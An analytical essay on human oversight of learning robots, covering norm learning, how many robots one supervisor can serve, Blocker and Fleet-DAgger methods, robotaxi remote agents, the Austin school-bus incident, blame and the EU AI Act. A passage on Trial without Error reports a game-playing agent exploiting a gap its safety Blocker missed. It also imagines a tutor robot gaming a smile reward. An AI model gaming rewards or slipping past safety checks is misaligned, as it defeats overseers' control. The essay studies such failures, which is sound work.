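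People's scores are a weak benchmark because the researchers paid participants based on how their personal scores ranked. This gave them a reason to compete but no direct reason to raise the combined total. The program's own score was 24% above the human average, so it did not succeed merely by being generous.

Yang and colleagues trained four programs to imitate the human games, and none scored as well as the program with the principles. The program trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poor ones, probably because its examples included no recoveries from a bad start. Earlier driving experiments with human-gated DAgger also supported including recoveries in a learner's examples.

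The experiment does not establish the researchers' conclusion that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. The imitators played only against other programs, and results from four small imitators are weak evidence about what a larger one could learn. The principles came from the same recordings, so the recordings contained the necessary information. The researchers added a comparison between good and bad games, which an imitator does not make if it treats every example as equally worth copying.

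It is also doubtful whether all three principles are norms. Yang and colleagues identified what successful players did, but did not ask what players expected of each other or resented. Even when the starting positions were equal, the car was more likely to go first, presumably because the pedestrian had more to lose from a collision. Many traffic codes require the opposite at marked crossings, to protect pedestrians. A machine that learned its norms from successful behaviour in this game would learn that the more vulnerable party should give way. Many people would reject that rule even though they would agree that traffic often works that way.

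### From software to robots

NormGym makes the newcomer's job easier than a robot's. The program supplies everyone's location, and a sanction is immediate, public and unmistakable. By contrast, a child who finds a robot rude may frown, go quiet or complain to her mother that evening. If a model overlooks 173 clear signs that its belief is wrong, there is little reason to expect it to do better with faint ones.

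In another respect the test is harder than real life, because most customs in a school are not arbitrary and a pre-trained model has already learned many of them from its training text. A score of 55% on invented norms is therefore more informative about the local customs left for a supervisor to teach. It doesn't mean that a robot would behave badly 45% of the time in a classroom.

The traffic game was played by real people, but they saw the program only as a moving shape on a screen and lost points for collisions. Higher scores show that they coordinated better with it, but don't establish whether they found it considerate. The school trial left the same question open.

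Contrasting cases could also be used in a small test of a taught robot. An adult would act out two or three cases for each behaviour the robot has learned, and several teachers who had not trained it would say what they would have done. Comparing their answers with the robot's responses would show whether it had learned a shared standard or one supervisor's habit. If the teachers disagreed, more training would not help, and the school would have to decide which standard the robot should follow.

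## Remote operators, many robots and responsibility for errors

In both studies that used SPARC with people, one person supervised one robot. A school that ran ten robots this way would need ten supervisors, each of whom could tutor a child instead. Supervision saves labour only if one person can oversee several robots, or if she steps in so rarely that she can do other work. Robotaxi companies already have one remote worker serve dozens of vehicles, and a maker of home robots sells remote operation as a feature.

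### When two robots need the same person

Suppose that a robot runs into difficulty six times an hour and each difficulty lasts 30 seconds. It then needs a person for this share of the time:

$$p = \frac{6 \times 30}{3600} = 0.05$$

Ten such robots need her for half of every hour in total, so she seems to have time to spare. But some of their difficulties overlap. If $N$ robots get into difficulty independently of each other, the chance that a robot in need finds her busy with another one is

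$$1-(1-p)^{N-1},$$

and the share of the time in which at least two robots need her is

$$1-(1-p)^N - Np(1-p)^{N-1}.$$

| Robots per person | Chance that a robot in need finds her busy | Share of time in which two or more need her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 19% | 2% |
| 10 | 37% | 9% |
| 20 | 62% | 26% |

If the operator cannot attend to a robot that waits for her answer, a child gets a late hint or none. Under passive approval, the robot instead carries out its proposal unchecked.

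If robots improve enough to need help half as often, one person can oversee twenty of them with about the same chance of being busy as she had with ten. Sharing staff helps even more. When ten people jointly serve a hundred robots, a robot that needs help finds all of them busy less than 3% of the time, compared with 37% when each person has ten robots of her own. But with shared staff, whoever answers will usually be a stranger to the child. Someone who joins for 30 seconds can't know that a child like Ben prefers to work things out himself.

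The calculation is too optimistic when many robots run into difficulty at once. For example, a fire drill would confuse every robot in a school within the same minute.

The robot in the Plymouth schools was far from ready to share a supervisor with other robots. At the speeds in the one-minute log, its supervisor spent over 40% of each session operating the tablet. Even if she had never looked at the child, she would have been busy almost half the times a second robot needed her. To share a supervisor, robots have to act without approval most of the time and call her when they need her.

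### The cost of blocking every harmful action

One way to save the supervisor's time is to train a program to do the blocking. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with software that learned to play three Atari games. They defined certain events as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action before it took effect. A neural network, the "Blocker", then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

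In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where catastrophes were simple to recognise, the Blocker stopped all of them and the player still learned the game. In *Road Runner*, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

The player in *Road Runner* could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An earlier version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the player learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker failed to stop this, and its training data probably contained nothing like it. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker let through only a twentieth as many deaths. Some of the failure therefore came from human labeling mistakes that the network had learned.

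A robot tutor that learned by maximising children's smiles might likewise find a gap, for instance by making jokes at another child's expense, if no supervisor had ever had to veto one. A robot that only imitates has no incentive to look for such gaps.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes to judge one action, $\rho$ is the number of actions she has to watch for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. But the player soon learned to avoid catastrophes, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If $\rho$ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

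The formula implies that teaching a robot tact would take a lot of supervision, because the worst remarks are rare. If one in a thousand of a robot's proposals would really hurt a child, collecting 120 examples would mean watching 120,000 proposals, or about 2,000 sessions like the 25 in Plymouth. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the learner seek out catastrophes early on. With a social robot, that would be acceptable only in rehearsals where an adult plays the child.

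They also tested whether a large penalty for each catastrophe could replace the Blocker. The player kept causing catastrophes, and in *Pong* this was because of catastrophic forgetting. It stopped attempting them only when the researchers ended all learning and removed the randomness from its choices. A robot that keeps learning after its supervisor leaves could forget a prohibition in the same way.

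### Deciding which robot gets help

Later methods kept the human but rationed her attention. Under *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a robot asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a high risk of failing at its task. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the idea to many robots and several people:

1. The program gives each robot a priority score based on its situation and its current policy.
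2. A person who is already helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people do not switch constantly.
3. Anyone who is free goes to the robot with the highest score that has no helper.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

The researchers' own scoring rule gives priority to robots that are stuck, then to uncertain ones, then to those likely to get stuck soon. They judged the rules by the "return on human effort",

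$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1+\text{total human time}},$$

where $M$ is the number of people and $N$ the number of robots. In their experiments, which included a simulated fleet of 100 robots and a small test with four real arms pushing blocks, their rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

This measure suits a warehouse better than a school. It rewards saving an hour of human time even if a few people are treated worse as a result, unless the designers penalize that treatment heavily enough. Hoque and colleagues also assume that all the humans would act the same way in a given situation and that all the robots share one policy. Supervisors of a social robot differ in taste, and a shared policy would spread one supervisor's habits to every school the fleet serves.

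Two papers from October 2026 propose ways to reduce the human's role further. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second program decides when to take over from the robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control. It learns alongside the robot, and a human remains only as a safety backstop. This arrangement has the same weakness as the Blocker, because the human has to notice the second program's mistakes.

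*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that learned jobs such as packaging phones. People first trained them with demonstrations and human-gated DAgger. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the workspace, without correcting the robots' actions. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of its recording from shortly before the attempt ended, searched for similar moments in successful attempts by the whole fleet, and trained the shared policy more heavily on what the successful robots had done there. On robots that had supplied none of the training data, the success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% (25 failures in 120 attempts) to 98.3% (2 failures in 120).

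This is strong evidence that a fleet can improve without continuous correction when failures do little harm and are easy to recognise. Failures of tact meet neither condition. The method needs failures to learn from, and a robot that humiliates a child cannot undo the harm. People would also have to mark each conversation as a success or a failure, and they may disagree about which it was. Adding robots would give them more conversations to mark.

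### Who answers when a robotaxi asks

Driverless taxis are the largest example of robots operating among the public with remote human help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026).

According to Waymo's letter to US Senator Edward Markey, the driving software sends a question when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an agent from a common pool answers within seconds. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice. This isn't supervised autonomy, because the agents do not watch the cars and nobody can veto a wrong decision that the software makes with high confidence.

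Other companies told Markey about similar arrangements, which differ in how much the human can do. The table also includes NEO, a home robot made by 1X.

| Company | Machine | Where the operators work | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Robotaxi | Half in the US, half in the Philippines | Answer questions, suggest a path |
| Tesla | Robotaxi | US | The same, and as a last resort drive the car at up to 10 mph |
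| May Mobility | Driverless shuttle or taxi | US | Suggest a route, approve unusual manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes |
| Aurora | Driverless truck | US | Give information and advice |
| 1X | Home humanoid | US | Control the whole robot in a booked session |

May Mobility's approvals come closest to SPARC, although they cover only manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often people step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count would mislead, since its software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of questions, but Waymo could also publish how many answers changed what a car did.

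Waymo's figures imply an average of at most 106 seconds of human attention per ride. Seventy agents working without pause for a week supply about 42 million seconds, spread over 400,000 rides. The true average must be lower, because agents also spend time waiting for questions, but it could be anything from a few seconds to more than a minute.

Markey's office also criticises delays in the connection. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second matters little because remote agents take seconds to answer, which also means they cannot prevent a sudden accident. When a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a student in Santa Monica, the agent became involved after the collision, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to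 the kerb. The student had minor injuries.

### A stranger in the living room

1X's NEO is a humanoid robot for household chores. The company opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 each. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a person with a virtual-reality headset controlled everything NEO did when The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing it that month. 1X planned to deliver the first robots by December 2026 but had not specified which functions would work without a human, according to OODAloop.

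An owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates the robot to do a job it has not mastered. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the robot, describes the safeguards. The employee can connect only at the agreed time and after the owner grants access. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while the employee is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and the owner can bar the robot from certain rooms.

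These sessions also train the robot's software, so NEO is a commercial version of learning from a human operator. Reports differ on how free owners are to refuse. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that early buyers would have to agree to let operators see inside their homes. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's published answers to customers, which promise that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Both may be true, because an owner could refuse to let the company train on their data and still need an operator for difficult chores. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the chief executive describes privacy as a sliding scale, where the robot works better the more data an owner gives up.

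Only the owner chooses a place on that scale. Her children, guests and cleaner have not signed anything, and a visitor may not know what the coloured lights mean. Blurring does not hide a letter on the table or disguise a voice, and the operator can hear as well as see through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Pedestrians near a robotaxi have even less say. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that its operators see and hear what the car picks up but have no access to riders' personal information, a promise that does little to protect pedestrians.

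Blurring would also make tact harder to teach. An operator who can't see a child's face can't tell whether the child is frightened or bored, and a robot trained on blurred pictures can't learn the difference. The Plymouth supervisor avoided this conflict by sitting in the room. A school that shared remote supervisors to save money would have to send unblurred video of its pupils to strangers or accept worse judgements about them.

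### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. Its software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt, according to the NTSB.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) named the agent's mistake as the cause while the investigation was still open. The agent's answer was certainly wrong, but Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, as The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports. In December 2025, Waymo had recalled its software because the cars might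 stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo believed a November update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The design also let one agent's mistaken one-word answer set the car moving when it was correctly standing still. Waymo measures its agents partly by how quickly they handle requests, and an agent who makes a mistake loses her certification until she has retrained. Markey's office asks why the car followed unsafe advice that it was supposedly able to reject. Rejecting it would have been difficult here, since the software lacked the very information it had requested. A safer rule would have kept the car stopped near a possible school bus unless two agents independently said the signals were off.

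### Who should take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on operators and pilots whose instruments had confused them.

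The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe fits her description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at her phone and was not blameless, but investigators had also criticised the company, so the case shows how unevenly blame can fall.

Defenders of human supervision reply that without it, nobody may be answerable. If a robot that has learned from thousands of examples insults a pupil, its engineers can say they never programmed the insult, and the school can say it only bought the robot. A supervisor with a veto is an identifiable person who could have stopped it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defend a version of this idea. They hold that an autonomous system's actions should be traceable to at least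 one designer or user who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

Elish's argument and this reply are compatible if blame depends on the control a person really had. A veto gives the supervisor control only if she has time to use it, can see what matters and is free to look. Consider three ways in which a cruel remark might get past her:

- She was looking at her phone. The fault is mostly hers.
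- The window was two seconds long and she needed three. The engineers set the window.
- She was helping another of her ten robots. In the example above, this happens 37% of the time, and whoever gave her ten robots could have worked that out beforehand.

All three would look the same in a log of the session, because the robot records only that nobody objected. If a school wants to assign responsibility fairly, the log also has to show how many robots she was handling, how much time she had and what was on her screen, so that the school can tell a careful supervisor from a negligent one.

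### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts part of this responsibility on the developer. It requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it;
- interpret its output correctly;
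- disregard, override or reverse that output; and
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. SPARC makes it easy for a supervisor to override the robot, but harder to interpret its proposals, because the supervisor cannot see why it proposes an action.

Only some robots count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. In the text adopted in 2024, the category includes AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if the product needs outside certification. A therapy robot sold as a medical device could qualify. It is less clear how far the rule covers household robots, since separate EU machinery rules also govern their safety. Article 14, on human oversight, does not directly apply to robotaxis because the Act leaves them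 to vehicle approval law.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, including evaluating what pupils have learned. A robot tutor that graded a child's answers to choose her next exercise would probably count, whereas one that only encouraged her might not. A separate article bans AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot tutor in an EU school therefore probably could not use a camera to detect that a child like Ana was frightened, but a human supervisor could still judge this from her face.

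The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. 1X does not expect to deliver NEO outside the United States before 2027, but European homes could still have the robot before any of these duties apply to it.

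Article 14 sets neither a maximum number of robots per person nor a minimum time for a correction, though both affect whether oversight is "effective". If a supervisor has a veto for each of ten robots but is busy with another robot more than a third of the time that one needs her help, she would have a good case that her employer had not given her the support Article 26 requires.
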